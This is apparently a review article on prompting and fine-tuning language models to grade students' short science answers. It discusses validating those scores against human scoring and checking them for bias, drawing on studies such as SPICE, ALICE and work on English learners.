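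2. For each subscore, count how often the model gave a point that the human scorers withheld, and how often it withheld a point that they gave. This shows the direction of the error.
3. Read the model's explanations for the wrong scores and find the commonest cause.
4. Choose one answer that shows this mistake, write out the correct reasoning, and add it to the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt and repeat if necessary.

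Cohn and colleagues suggest stopping when the model makes no mistakes on the validation set, when it makes more than in the previous round, or when there are too few suitable answers left to keep the examples balanced. In 2024 they did one round per question.

The researchers' main example is the Runoff Direction point on Q3. GPT-4 wrongly gave this point five times for every two times it wrongly withheld it. More than half of the undeserved points went to students who said that "the arrows" needed to change direction, when only the runoff arrow did. The researchers added one of these answers to the prompt, with an explanation of why it should not get the point.

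### Four versions of a prompt for GPT-4

The 2024 study drew on 270 students and tested four versions of the GPT-4 prompt for each question. The first version had the rubric and no examples, and the second added four or five scored examples. The third added written reasons to those examples, and the fourth added the results of active learning, which brought the number of examples to between nine and twelve. GPT-4 is an old model, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but few other comparisons show what each addition did.

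The last row below converts the published accuracies into numbers of mistakes. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 53 answers per question, or 477 decisions about individual points.

| QWK with the human scores | Rubric only | Examples added | Reasons added | Active learning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Q2 total | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Q3 total | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
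| Q2 reasoning about arrow direction | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Q3 Runoff Direction | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Decisions that differed from the human scorer's, out of 477 | 47 | 40 | 34 | 22 |

Overall, each addition helped, and the full method roughly halved the number of mistakes, but no single addition helped on every question. Q1 asks for one simple idea, and GPT-4 scored it perfectly with four plain examples. On Q2, which the human scorers had found hardest to score, plain examples made the total scores less accurate, and adding reasons helped most. On Q3, adding reasons made the total scores less accurate until active learning stopped GPT-4 from using the same piece of a student's answer to justify two different points.

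The last step also roughly doubled the number of examples, so some of its benefit may have come from having more examples of any kind. The study did not test the effect of the number of examples separately.

### Overfitting

Overfitting means tuning a grader so closely to the answers used to develop it that it does worse on new ones. It usually happens during training, but revising a prompt can have a similar effect.

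The clearest case came from Q2, where GPT-4 had been giving the Arrow Size point to students who wrote that the arrow represents "the amount of absorption", an answer the human scorers had decided not to accept. The researchers tried to correct this with a worked example, but GPT-4 then began to misscore other answers it had previously scored correctly. Presumably it had generalized from the example more broadly than they intended.

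The researchers used the Runoff Direction subscore to illustrate active learning, but mistakes on that subscore rose from four to six on the test answers after the active learning step. A correction that makes sense for the validation answers may not help with new ones.

Cohn and colleagues also count Q1 and the Q2 reasoning points as cases of overfitting, but the evidence for these is weak. On Q1, the number of mistakes rose from none to two when reasons were added, then fell to one. With 53 answers, these changes could easily be due to chance.

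The fall in QWK from 0.47 to 0.30 on reasoning about arrow direction is less serious than it looks, because accuracy was 92% with both prompts, which means four mistakes each time. The published figures fit a test set in which only two students had earned the point. With the rubric alone, GPT-4 gave it to both of them and to four others. With the full prompt, it gave it to one of them and to three others. The drop therefore comes from one student whose point GPT-4 missed, partly offset by one fewer undeserved point.

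When the reasons were too detailed, however, GPT-4 started to rely on particular words. It sometimes gave credit for the phrase "arrow size" even when the student had used it incorrectly, and it failed to recognise that "run off" and "runoff" were the same thing.

For the later tasks, Cohn and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting by adding only one corrected example during active learning, aimed at the most persistent error, and by moving more of the scorers' decisions into the general guidelines.

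A model doesn't always apply an example to similar answers, though. On the Engineering Task, GPT-4 had failed to connect words such as "cost" with the design constraints, so the researchers added reasoning showing that answers about trade-offs between cost, runoff and absorption earn 2 points. A student in the test set wrote that one design had better cost and worse absorption, and the other the reverse. GPT-4 recognised the trade-off but withheld the points because the student had not mentioned the constraints "by name", although the prompt didn't require that.

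### Results on the Rules and Debugging Tasks

*CoTAL*, which first appeared in 2025 and was later revised, tested the method on answers from 175 sixth-graders at one US public school. It compared the method with a plain prompt that had no examples and asked only for scores. The test sets were small, with 32 answers for the Rules Task and 33 for the Debugging Task.

| | Rules, plain prompt | Rules, full prompt | Debugging, plain prompt | Debugging, full prompt |
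|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average QWK per subscore | 0.826 | 0.916 | 0.567 | 0.706 |
| QWK for the total | 0.930 | 0.968 | 0.561 | 0.779 |
| Wrong subscores | 13 of 288 | 8 of 288 | 21 of 165 | 16 of 165 |
| Totals wrong by two or more points | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The paper's headline gain of 38.9% is the relative increase in QWK for the Debugging total, from 0.561 to 0.779. Active learning did not contribute, because the prompt for this task was already too long to fit another example into GPT-4. The gain came from the initial examples, their reasons, the guidelines and the added context. Later models accept much longer prompts, so prompt length should rarely be a problem now.

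With the plain prompt, 19 of GPT-4's 21 wrong subscores on the Debugging Task gave points that the human scorers had withheld. The full prompt reduced this imbalance, but GPT-4 still did poorly on some of the five errors in the program. For the error in which the program sets the absorption limit too late, QWK rose only from 0.178 to 0.404.

On the Rules Task, the total reached a QWK of 0.968, but 10 of the 32 students still got the wrong total, down from 17 with the plain prompt. Most of the wrong totals were off by one point, which QWK barely penalises on a scale from 0 to 9. This accuracy could be enough for a teacher who only wants to know who needs help, but if students see their totals, they would probably complain about the errors.

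Gains on individual subscores need even more caution. The largest improvement on the Rules Task was for the "equal to" condition, where the value for the point rose from 0.467 to 0.784. With 32 answers, this means the number of mistakes fell from two to one. Nearly all the students had earned the point, so a single answer could change the value this much.

Cohn and colleagues also report that GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 94.7% of 550 answers across three tasks. That implies 29 errors, but the errors they list for each task don't add up to 29, so the figures for each task are a better guide. On the third task, the Engineering Task, GPT-4 already agreed closely with the human scorers under the plain prompt, so there was little room for improvement.

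### Letting the model write the rubric

All of these prompts depend on a rubric that people wrote. In their Mixtral experiment, Wu and colleagues also compared the model's own rubrics with human ones as scoring instructions. Mixtral scored 100 answers to each of the 12 questions, balanced across levels.

| Analytic rubric in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Written by people | 50.4% |
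| Written by Mixtral, with the experts' holistic rubric and analytic rubrics for the other 11 questions as guides | 54.6% |

Since the questions had two or three levels, random guessing would have been right between a third and half of the time. So without an analytic rubric, Mixtral did no better than guessing.

Mixtral graded about 4 percentage points more accurately with its own rubric than with the human one. This difference could be chance, because there were only 12 questions and accuracy varied by about 10 percentage points from question to question. Wu and colleagues suspect that Mixtral follows rules more easily when they are worded in its own style. They may be right, but higher accuracy doesn't mean that the generated rules were better tests of understanding. For a question about a ball in warm air, the experts' rule is that the air particles move faster when thermal energy reaches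 the ball. One of Mixtral's rules, written with less guidance, is that they move slower at a lower temperature. A scientist would regard the two as equivalent, but a student who can explain what happens when the ball is cold may not understand what happens when it warms up.

### Why scored answers helped GPT-4 and misled Mixtral

Scored answers led Mixtral to write rules about keywords, but they generally improved GPT-4's scoring. These results are compatible because Mixtral used the answers to write rules, while GPT-4 used them to score.

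Mixtral used scored answers to write a rubric, so it had to infer what the good ones had in common. Good answers to a question about heating water nearly always contain the words "water molecules", so a rule that checks for those words fits the examples well. GPT-4 already had a human-written rubric, so its examples only had to show how to apply it. In the full version of the method, each example also included reasons that linked the student's words to a line of the rubric.

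That last difference may matter as much as the first. When Cohn and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples with scores but no reasons, scoring became perfect on Q1 but got worse on the Q2 total. GPT-4 also had trouble with keywords, even with a human rubric. Because the models differed in ability too, the two studies can't show how much each difference contributed.

Lee and colleagues, who share several authors with the Mixtral study, come closer to a direct test. They tried six prompts on the same answers, with these average accuracies:

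| | Neither question nor rubric | Step-by-step reasons added | Question, rubric and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scored examples | 54.9% | 55.3% | 68.3% |
| Four scored examples | 66.0% | 65.2% | 69.8% |

Scored examples raised GPT-4's accuracy by 11 points when it had neither the question nor the rubric, but the same examples added only 1.5 points when it had both. Without the question, almost any information would have helped GPT-4 judge the answers.

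The average effect was small, but examples affected some questions much more than others. They raised accuracy from 67.9% to 90.8% on one question and lowered it from 58.9% to 42.3% on another, so a teacher has to try the prompt with and without examples for each question.

The first two columns of the table's top row test only the effect of adding "Let's think step by step", which seems to make no difference without a rubric. They don't test whether written reasons help, because the basic instructions already asked for a short explanation, and GPT-4 gave one under every prompt except the one with plain scored examples. The study also can't separate the benefit of the rubric from that of step-by-step reasons, because no prompt included the rubric without asking for those reasons.

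### How many scored answers each method needs

A few-shot prompt includes only a few scored answers, but people need additional scored answers to find out what is wrong with the prompt.

Cohn and colleagues (2024) found the model's recurring mistakes by comparing its scores with human scores on roughly 200 answers per question that were not in the prompt. For the later tasks, they had about 125 answers for examples and error-finding together, which is still far more than a teacher would have from one class of 26.

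Lee and colleagues developed their prompts using a procedure called WRVRT, for writing, reviewing, validating, revising and testing. One researcher with a background in chemistry education wrote the prompts, and three others, with expertise in science education, language models and computer science, reviewed them. The team then tried the prompts on scored answers outside the test set and revised them until no more changes seemed necessary. They made three revisions, two after review and one after validation. The reviewers found most of the problems without needing any scored answers. However, reviewing requires colleagues with the right expertise, and they can only catch mistakes that are visible in the prompt. They would not have guessed from reading a prompt, for example, that GPT-4 would use one phrase to justify two points.

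Another approach is to train a small model and reuse what it learned from earlier questions. Agarwal, Moghimi and Haudek (2025), in *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy*, call answers to related questions "near-domain data". They tested the idea in undergraduate biology, where 2,861 students explained how one mutation would affect replication (copying DNA), transcription (copying DNA into RNA) and translation (building a protein).

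The researchers trained BERT on 1,430 scored answers about replication, then on answers about transcription, and finally on answers about translation. Because of the earlier training, the model needed only about 107 transcription answers to reach roughly 90% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for a model trained from scratch on all 1,430. It needed only about 36 translation answers to reach 82.6%, compared with 82.8% for a model trained from scratch.

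The model graded translation answers very badly before it was given any scored examples of them. The mutation has no effect on replication or transcription, so the model had learned to reward students for saying that nothing would happen. But the mutation does affect translation, so without new scored answers the model would have penalised many students who were right. A few dozen examples were enough to reverse this.

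The method took more scoring than the figure of 36 suggests, because the researchers also used 429 scored validation answers per question to decide when to stop training. They don't report how well it works without them. A teacher who had scored 429 answers would have little reason to limit the other set to 36.

| Method | Scored answers in the prompt or training set for a new question | Other scored answers used in development |
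|---|---|---|
| Prompting with active learning (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) | 9 to 12 | About 200 to the same question |
| WRVRT (Lee and colleagues) | 4 | A validation set of unstated size |
| Near-domain training (Agarwal and colleagues) | About 36 or 107 | 429 to the same question, and at least 1,859 to related ones |
| Model-written rubric (Wu and colleagues) | None in the best version | Human rubrics for 11 other questions |

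Agarwal and colleagues report that their trained models beat GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but they gave the GPT models sample answers and no rubric, so the comparison is weak evidence of how those models would perform with a well-written prompt. Near-domain training makes most sense for a department or publisher that asks similar questions every year and has kept the scored answers. Prompting is far more practical for a single teacher with a new question.

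Such a teacher can also manage with fewer than 200 scored answers, because the aim is to find mistakes that recur. A mistake that affects one answer in ten should turn up about four times in a batch of 40. Rarer mistakes may go unnoticed, but they affect fewer students. The teacher needs to set aside some scored answers for testing, since a prompt corrected on one batch will nearly always look better on that batch than on the next.

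### Examples and reasons with newer models

GPT-4 and Mixtral needed prompting to write out their reasoning. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, work through a problem before answering without being told to. This could make parts of the method unnecessary, such as the request for step-by-step reasons.

The later version of *CoTAL* briefly reports that, in more recent work by Cohn and colleagues, reasoning models kept more closely to the constraints in the prompt and were better at citing evidence from students' answers. But the researchers still needed several rounds of human scoring, prompt revision and choosing examples. They give no figures, so it isn't clear how much those rounds improved the scores.

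Some of this work will probably remain as models improve. An example with reasons shows the model both how to reason from a rubric and what these particular scorers decided. A better model needs less help with the reasoning, but it still can't work out how the scorers settled a case that the rubric leaves open. A sentence in the guidelines may be enough to convey such a decision to a newer model, without an example. A teacher can test whether examples are still needed by running the prompt with and without them on the same scored answers, and keeping only those that improve the model's scoring.

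## Checking the model's scores against human scores

To find out whether a prompt will work on the next class's answers, a teacher or researcher has to compare the model's scores with human scores on answers that weren't used to write the prompt.

### The testing procedure

1. Before writing the prompt, set aside a random sample of answers as a test set. Don't use them as examples or look at them while revising.
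2. Have people score the test set without seeing the model's scores.
3. Run the finished prompt on the test set and compute agreement for each subscore as well as for the total.
4. Count undeserved points and missed points separately.
5. Count how many scores are wrong by one point and how many by more.
6. Group the answers by their human score and compare the model's accuracy across the groups.
7. Run the same prompt several times and see how many scores change.
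8. Compare the errors for students who differ in ways that should not affect their scores, such as how fluently they write.

Cohn and colleagues set aside 20% of the answers to each of the later SPICE tasks for testing. They excluded answers that the human scorers had discussed, because the prompt included decisions from those discussions. This was sensible, but scorers tend to discuss harder answers, so the test set may have been slightly easier than a normal batch.

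A test set only works once. If a teacher corrects the prompt after seeing the results, the next fair test needs new answers.

### How little 32 answers can show

On the Engineering Task, GPT-4 scored 4 of the 32 test answers incorrectly with the plain prompt (12.5%) and 2 with the full prompt (about 6%). Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence intervals for these error rates are wide and largely overlap, running from 4% to 29% for the plain prompt and from 1% to 21% for the full prompt.

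Comparing the prompts answer by answer doesn't help much either. At best, the full prompt corrected two of the four errors and introduced no new ones. If two equally good prompts differed on two answers, the same prompt would be right both times in half of such tests.

A small test set can also miss a problem entirely. A mistake that affects one answer in 20 has roughly a one in five chance of not appearing in a set of 32 answers. Measuring an error rate of 6% to within three percentage points would take about 240 answers, more than most teachers will ever score for one question.

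The mix of scores makes this worse because 63% of all students scored 0 on the Engineering Task. A test set of 32 therefore probably contains about 20 zeros and only about three answers at each of the other levels. Such a set provides almost no evidence of whether GPT-4 can distinguish a 2 from a 3. A grader that gave every student 0 would be right 63% of the time, although its QWK would be 0.

Small samples can reveal large problems. On the Debugging Task, the plain prompt produced 10 wrong totals out of 33, and all 10 were too high. If errors were equally likely in both directions, all 10 would fall on the same side only about once in 500 tests. So 33 answers were enough to show that this grader tended to score too high, though not to measure precisely how often it was wrong.

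### Why a single figure can mislead

The number of wrong scores on the Engineering Task fell from four to two, but QWK also fell slightly, from 0.970 to 0.965. Cohn and colleagues attribute the lower QWK to one answer that GPT-4 scored wrong by more than a point.

QWK can fall while accuracy rises because it equals 1 minus a fraction, the total of the squared misses over the total expected by chance. Four one-point misses add up to 4. One one-point miss and one two-point miss add up to 1 + 4 = 5. For 32 answers with this task's spread of scores, the chance total is roughly 124, so

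$$1 - \frac{4 \times 1^2}{124} \approx 0.968 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \frac{1^2 + 2^2}{124} \approx 0.960$$

These are close to the published figures. A three-point miss would add 9 to the total, more than eight one-point misses together.

The larger error was probably the 3 points GPT-4 gave a student who wrote that Morgan should check "other amounts of rainfall". A teacher relying on that score would have thought the student understood why the tests were unfair. Many teachers would mind this more than a couple of one-point errors, so it is reasonable that QWK penalises it heavily. But a teacher who wants to know how many students will get a wrong score needs the count of errors. With 32 answers, neither change is good evidence that one prompt is better than the other.

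QWK also ignores the direction of errors. On the Rules Task, GPT-4 with the plain prompt gave 7 undeserved points and missed 6 deserved ones. During active learning, the researchers tried to reduce the undeserved points. With the full prompt, GPT-4 gave only 1 undeserved point but missed 7 deserved ones. It was more accurate overall, but 8 of its 10 wrong totals were too low. A teacher who knew this could tell students to question any point they lost. The same advice would miss most of the errors on the Debugging Task, where GPT-4 usually erred by giving too much credit.

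Totals can also hide errors in the subscores. Suppose a student doing the Debugging Task finds the misplaced absorption limit but not the wrong absorption value, and the model gives credit for the value but not the limit. The total is right, but a teacher who plans a lesson from the subscores will reteach the error the student already found.

### Running the same prompt more than once

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model given the same prompt can score the same student's answer differently on another day. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Cohn and colleagues set it to 0, which makes the output nearly the same each time, but people using a model through a chat window often can't change the setting.

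Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, measured how much scores vary between runs. They used 996 expert-labelled answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection of student answers to science questions. Models from three families (GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen) scored every answer three times, giving 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions, such as whether the answer contained the right concepts and related them correctly. Zhao and Li averaged the five scores, counted an average of 3 or more as "correct", and compared the results with the experts' labels.

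| | GPT | DeepSeek | Qianwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, average of three runs | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.981 |
| Exact agreement between runs | 36% | 72% | 41% |
| Average difference between runs (0 to 4 scale) | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Average score | 2.16 | 2.08 | 1.99 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 77 | 86 | 44 |
| Correct answers rejected | 77 | 73 | 125 |

GPT's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.977 when averaged over three runs and 0.935 for a single run, which is what a teacher would normally use. Two runs gave an answer exactly the same score only 36% of the time. The correlation was still high because scores varied much more between different answers than between repeated scorings of the same answer.

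Most of the changes were small. A difference of 0.24 is slightly more than the effect of a one-point change on one of the five dimensions. A difference of this size hardly matters for an answer scored around 1, but it can move an answer near the cut-off from correct to incorrect.

DeepSeek was by far the most consistent of the three models but made slightly more errors than GPT, so consistent scores are not necessarily accurate. Qianwen made 169 errors, not many more than GPT's 154, but it rejected half of the 250 or so answers that the experts had marked correct. Lowering its cut-off to 2.5 would have let it accept 79% of them, along with more of the incorrect ones. GPT's accuracy of 84.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because about three quarters of all the answers were incorrect and a grader that rejected every answer would have been right 75% of the time.

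Using several models doesn't solve the problem. All three models were wrong about the same 89 answers, more than half of GPT's errors. Averaging all nine scores for each answer gave 84.3% accuracy, no better than GPT alone. A teacher who trusted any score the three models agreed on would miss those 89 errors.

Zhao and Li don't name the model versions, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. They also compared the models' scores with the experts' existing labels rather than with new scores from teachers. The gap between high reliability and low exact agreement doesn't depend on either point.

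Repeated runs can also help show whether one model is better than another. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a benchmark of 14 sets of essays and short answers, ran three models three times on about a fifth of the test answers. The ranking of the models barely changed, which is reassuring for someone choosing a model, but individual students' scores could still have changed between runs.

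Models can also change over longer periods. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite an essay-scoring study in which GPT-4's reliability fell from 0.843 to 0.779 over 90 days. A teacher who reuses a prompt the following year should therefore test it again, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

### Partly correct answers

An average can also hide which students' answers the model gets wrong. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues tested this with two questions for Israeli high-school students. One asked how carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke makes exercise harder, and the other asked why a man with anaemia (too few red blood cells) finds exercise difficult. Both used the same rubric of ten yes-or-no categories.

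The training answers came from 669 students at 25 schools. Two years later, another 152 students answered both questions for the test. The rubric's author scored all the test answers, and these scores were the standard for judging everyone else's.

The researchers compared several graders with this standard:

- **A second human expert**, after a short refresher on the rubric.
- **A fine-tuned classifier**, based on a Hebrew version of BERT. The researchers trained a separate one for each category of each question, 20 in all, on the 669 students' answers.
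- **GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5**, with a separate prompt for each category. The prompts contained scoring instructions and ten scored examples, half of which earned the category. Each model scored each category three times, and the majority decided.

Running the two newest models cost about $1,000, or roughly $1.60 per answer for each model.

The table shows how many of the ten categories, on average, each grader scored differently from the rubric's author. The first number in each cell is for the smoking question and the second is for the anaemia question.

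| Categories the answer earned | Second human | Fine-tuned classifier | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 1.10 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.08 / 0.50 | 0.23 / 0.75 | 1.32 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 5.14 |
| 4 | 0.45 / 0.14 | 1.27 / 0.86 | 2.25 / 2.50 | 1.33 / 4.25 |
| 6 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 1.29 | 2.96 / 2.61 | 1.61 / 4.06 |
| 8 | 0.12 / 0.42 | 0.56 / 1.23 | 1.38 / 1.32 | 0.88 / 2.70 |
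| 10 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 1.18 | 0.09 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 2.18 |
| All answers | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.88 | 1.66 / 1.42 | 0.91 / 3.86 |

GPT-5.2 scored complete answers almost perfectly and did fairly well on answers with nothing right. But on answers to the smoking question that earned six categories, it got about three of the ten categories wrong. This doesn't show in its overall average of 1.66 wrong categories, which means it agreed with the expert on 83% of the yes-or-no decisions. The classifier also did worse on most partly correct answers, though by much less. The second human averaged no more than 0.67 wrong categories at any level.

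The second human, who knew the rubric, could score partly correct answers accurately, so those answers contained enough information to score. They are probably a little harder for anyone to score than other answers. On the smoking question, the second human was least accurate on answers with three categories.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit the pattern. It was the best of the prompted models on the smoking question and by far the worst on the anaemia question, although the two questions are very similar and share a rubric. On anaemia, it did worst on answers that deserved no points. Any error on these answers must be an undeserved point, so Claude gave them credit for more than five of the ten categories on average, slightly worse than tossing a coin for each category. The researchers call its behaviour erratic and don't explain it. Someone who had tested Claude only on the smoking question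 would have chosen it for both, which is a good reason to test a grader separately on every question.

GPT-4o made fewer errors when prompts included more examples, but most of the improvement came from going from two examples to four or six. Between two examples and ten, the average number of categories it got wrong fell from 1.89 to 1.40 on the smoking question and from 2.01 to 1.38 on the anaemia question. GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4o with the same prompts.

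That last result is weak evidence about GPT-5.2, because earlier researchers had developed the prompts for GPT-4o. The examples were also random, with no written reasons and no attempt to correct recurring mistakes. A more careful prompt might have done better, especially on partly correct answers. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The standard also favoured some graders over others because it was one person's scores. That person had written the rubric, scored most of the classifier's training answers and given the second human the refresher. The classifier could therefore learn that person's habits from hundreds of examples, while the prompted models were given ten per category. The study used only two questions, and the 152 test answers to each were spread over 11 levels, so each level's average is based on about 14 answers. The exact numbers would change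 with a new sample, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o both showed the same pattern on both questions.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, found something similar with a different method. They had 17 small open models label answers from SciEntsBank and from Beetle, a collection about basic electricity. They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that normally estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Here the models took the place of the students, and the student answers took the place of the questions. In its simplest form, the probability that model $i$ labels answer $j$ correctly is

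$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the difficulty of the answer. If the two are equal, the model is right half of the time. If ability is one unit higher, it is right 73% of the time. The researchers also allowed each model to be better or worse on particular questions.

On the hardest fifth of the SciEntsBank answers, the accuracy of the models they highlight ranged from 2.1% to 16.6%. Low accuracy is expected, because an answer counts as hard if most of the models got it wrong. It is more useful to know that the models often labelled hard partly correct answers as correct, so these students would not learn that something was missing. The models also tended to label other hard answers as partly correct, whatever was wrong with them. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues did not report whether their models were too generous or too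 harsh on partly correct answers. These results fill part of that gap, but only for models much smaller than GPT-5.2.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

The Israeli results suggest that a fine-tuned classifier grades better, at least when researchers have hundreds of scored answers to the same question, but a teacher with a new question has no scored answers to it.

The German benchmark *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the advantage remains on new questions. It contains 16,572 student answers to 112 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. Each answer has a score for overall correctness and, except in mathematics, scores for how well the student used particular scientific concepts and for skills such as reasoning. The researchers trained models on answers to 90 of the questions, then tested them on other answers to those questions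 and on answers to the remaining 22.

The researchers measured performance with macro-F1. For each score level, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that level with the share of answers at that level that it correctly identifies. Macro-F1 averages the levels equally, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common level. The table shows the best result of each kind, out of 100. GPT-5-mini received no scored examples.

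| | Trained models, familiar questions | Trained models, new questions | GPT-5-mini, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall correctness | 76.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Use of concepts | 72.5 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| Skills | 71.8 | 65.4 | 59.5 |

On new questions, the trained models were only 3.4 points ahead of GPT-5-mini for overall correctness and matched it for the use of concepts, but had a clearer lead on skills. These models were the best of many trained versions, so the comparison slightly overstates their advantage. GPT-5-mini's results also depended heavily on the rubric. Its result for overall correctness was 43.3 with only the names of the levels and 64.0 when their descriptions were added.

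As in the Israeli study, the middle levels were difficult to score. Some of the errors probably also reflect an unsettled scoring standard, because agreement between the human scorers varied a lot, with a QWK of 0.86 for chemistry concepts but only 0.65 for chemistry skills.

Training and careful prompting can work together. The *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring* (Gombert, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on an earlier release of the German data. The winning team fine-tuned several open models, turned the rubrics into checklists and decision trees, and combined the models' outputs by voting. Scoring answers to new questions remained one of the competitors' main difficulties.

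With a good rubric, a teacher who prompts a model to score a new question therefore loses fairly little accuracy compared with training a model for that question.

These results may not fully carry over to another classroom. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university exams, concludes from earlier work that reliability depends on the model, the rubric, the language and how specialised the subject is. In one study it describes, ChatGPT scored medical students' short answers 0.37 to 0.47 points too high on a five-point scale, but the difference disappeared when the prompt included a rubric for the specific question. Good published results are a reason to try a grader, but they can't replace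 testing it on one's own students' answers.

### Differences between groups of students

A grader can be accurate on average and still be unfair to some students. In science, the main worry is that it will mark students down for how they write instead of scoring what they know.

In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of BERT to score answers to 21 written questions from California's eighth-grade science test. They trained each version on answers from English learners, other students, or both. Then they checked whether the gap between the two groups' average scores was the same in BERT's scoring as in the human scoring.

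For questions with about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from English learners, the researchers found no significant change in the gap between English learners and other students. For questions with only about 200, the result depended on which students' answers the model was trained on. Human scorers put the two groups 0.49 points apart on a scale from 0 to 2. A model trained on the natural mixture of students gave a similar gap of 0.47. Training on equal numbers from each group reduced it to 0.37, and training only on English learners reduced it to 0.14. If the human scores are right, a smaller gap means the model was too generous to English learners compared with other students, and some English learners could miss out on help.

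Guo and colleagues conclude that enough training data removes the bias, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Only five questions had about 1,000 answers from English learners. With five questions, the statistical test they used can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so it could not have found even a large difference significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Comparing average scores also misses errors that cancel out. A model could give some English learners undeserved points and withhold deserved points from others without changing the gap in average scores. The researchers did compare accuracy between models, but on both groups of students together, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the scores were for English learners.

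Feser and Tschisgale (2026) compared the quality of the writing directly in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, using 116 answers by ninth-grade students in Hamburg. The students had to explain why one astronaut on a spacewalk cannot hear another shouting, but can hear the shouting faintly once their helmets touch. Sound needs something to travel through, and the touching helmets provide it.

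An expert scored each answer once for understanding and once for language. The language score ran from 0 to 4 and covered vocabulary and sentence structure, but not spelling or punctuation. The researchers then scored the answers for understanding in eleven ways, nine with trained classifiers and two with prompted models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. In all eleven, answers with weaker language were more likely to be scored too low. For each point lower on the language scale, the odds of underscoring were 1.3 to 3.9 times as high. A method that underscored 10% of answers at one language level would underscore about 13% to 30% at the level below.

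The link was not statistically significant for every approach, and the study used only one question and a fairly small number of answers. Still, all eleven results pointed in the same direction, which is hard to dismiss even though they are not independent, because every approach scored the same answers. Language may also have influenced the expert's judgment of understanding, despite instructions to ignore it. If so, the true effect on the graders could be larger or smaller than measured.

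The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since an English learner can write a clear explanation and a native speaker can write a muddled one. Feser and Tschisgale also describe mixed findings from earlier work. Spelling and minor grammatical errors seem to have little effect on trained classifiers. One study found that language models give more weight to language than human scorers do, while another found no difference in scoring accuracy between native and non-native writers.

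Neither study compared speakers of different dialects. Results for English learners may not apply to dialect speakers, because a fluent student who writes in a dialect can still use constructions that a model treats as mistakes.

Automated scoring may also treat concise writers differently, a possibility that Gurin Schleifer and colleagues mention but did not test. On the SciEntsBank answers, Zhao and Li found that length alone could barely separate correct answers from incorrect ones (0.585 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so length is a poor reason to give an answer a higher score. A teacher can check whether a model treats short answers differently by comparing the missed points in the shortest third of the answers with those in the longest third.

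One class is usually too small for checks like these. If four students out of 26 are English learners, two errors among them could easily be due to chance. Teachers would need to combine results from several classes and questions, which schools or developers are better placed to do.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues argue that fairness should also be judged across answers of different quality. Students who are partly right are often still working an idea out, and the researchers cite earlier work suggesting that such students can make better use of feedback than students who know less. Wrong scores may therefore harm them more. The model is most accurate on fully correct answers, but the students who wrote them have little to learn from its feedback.

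The researchers did not measure whether these scoring errors held any students back. A student who is partly right on one question may be completely right on the next, so the errors would not always affect the same students, as a bias against weak writers might. But within a single lesson, partly correct answers are often the ones a teacher most needs to understand, and judging by these two questions, they are also where a prompted model's scores most need checking.

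## Finding out why scores differ and revising the rubric or the question

Testing a model grader on answers that a person has already scored shows where the two disagree, but not which score is right or whether the prompt, the rubric or the question is at fault. The right fix depends on the cause, and fixing the wrong thing can make the scoring worse.

### Sorting disagreements by cause

The SPICE researchers' practice suggests a procedure that a teacher or researcher could follow:

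1. Collect the answers that the model and the human scorer scored differently, one subscore at a time. Take them from the answers used to develop the prompt, and leave the test set alone.
2. Give each answer to two people without showing them either score. Ask them to score it and to point to the line of the rubric or guidelines that decides the matter.
3. Reveal both scores and read the model's explanation.
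4. Assign the disagreement to one of the causes in the table.
5. Count the cases under each cause, and change something only when the cause recurs.

A teacher working alone can do the second step by rescoring the answers a few days later.

| Cause | What shows it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The model misapplied a clear rule | Both people give the human score and point to the same line, which was in the prompt | The prompt, by adding a guideline, some background or a corrected example |
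| The human scorer erred | Both people give the model's score and point to the same line | The human score, after checking similar answers |
| The rubric does not settle the case | The two people disagree, or they agree but can't find a line that decides it | The rubric, followed by rescoring |
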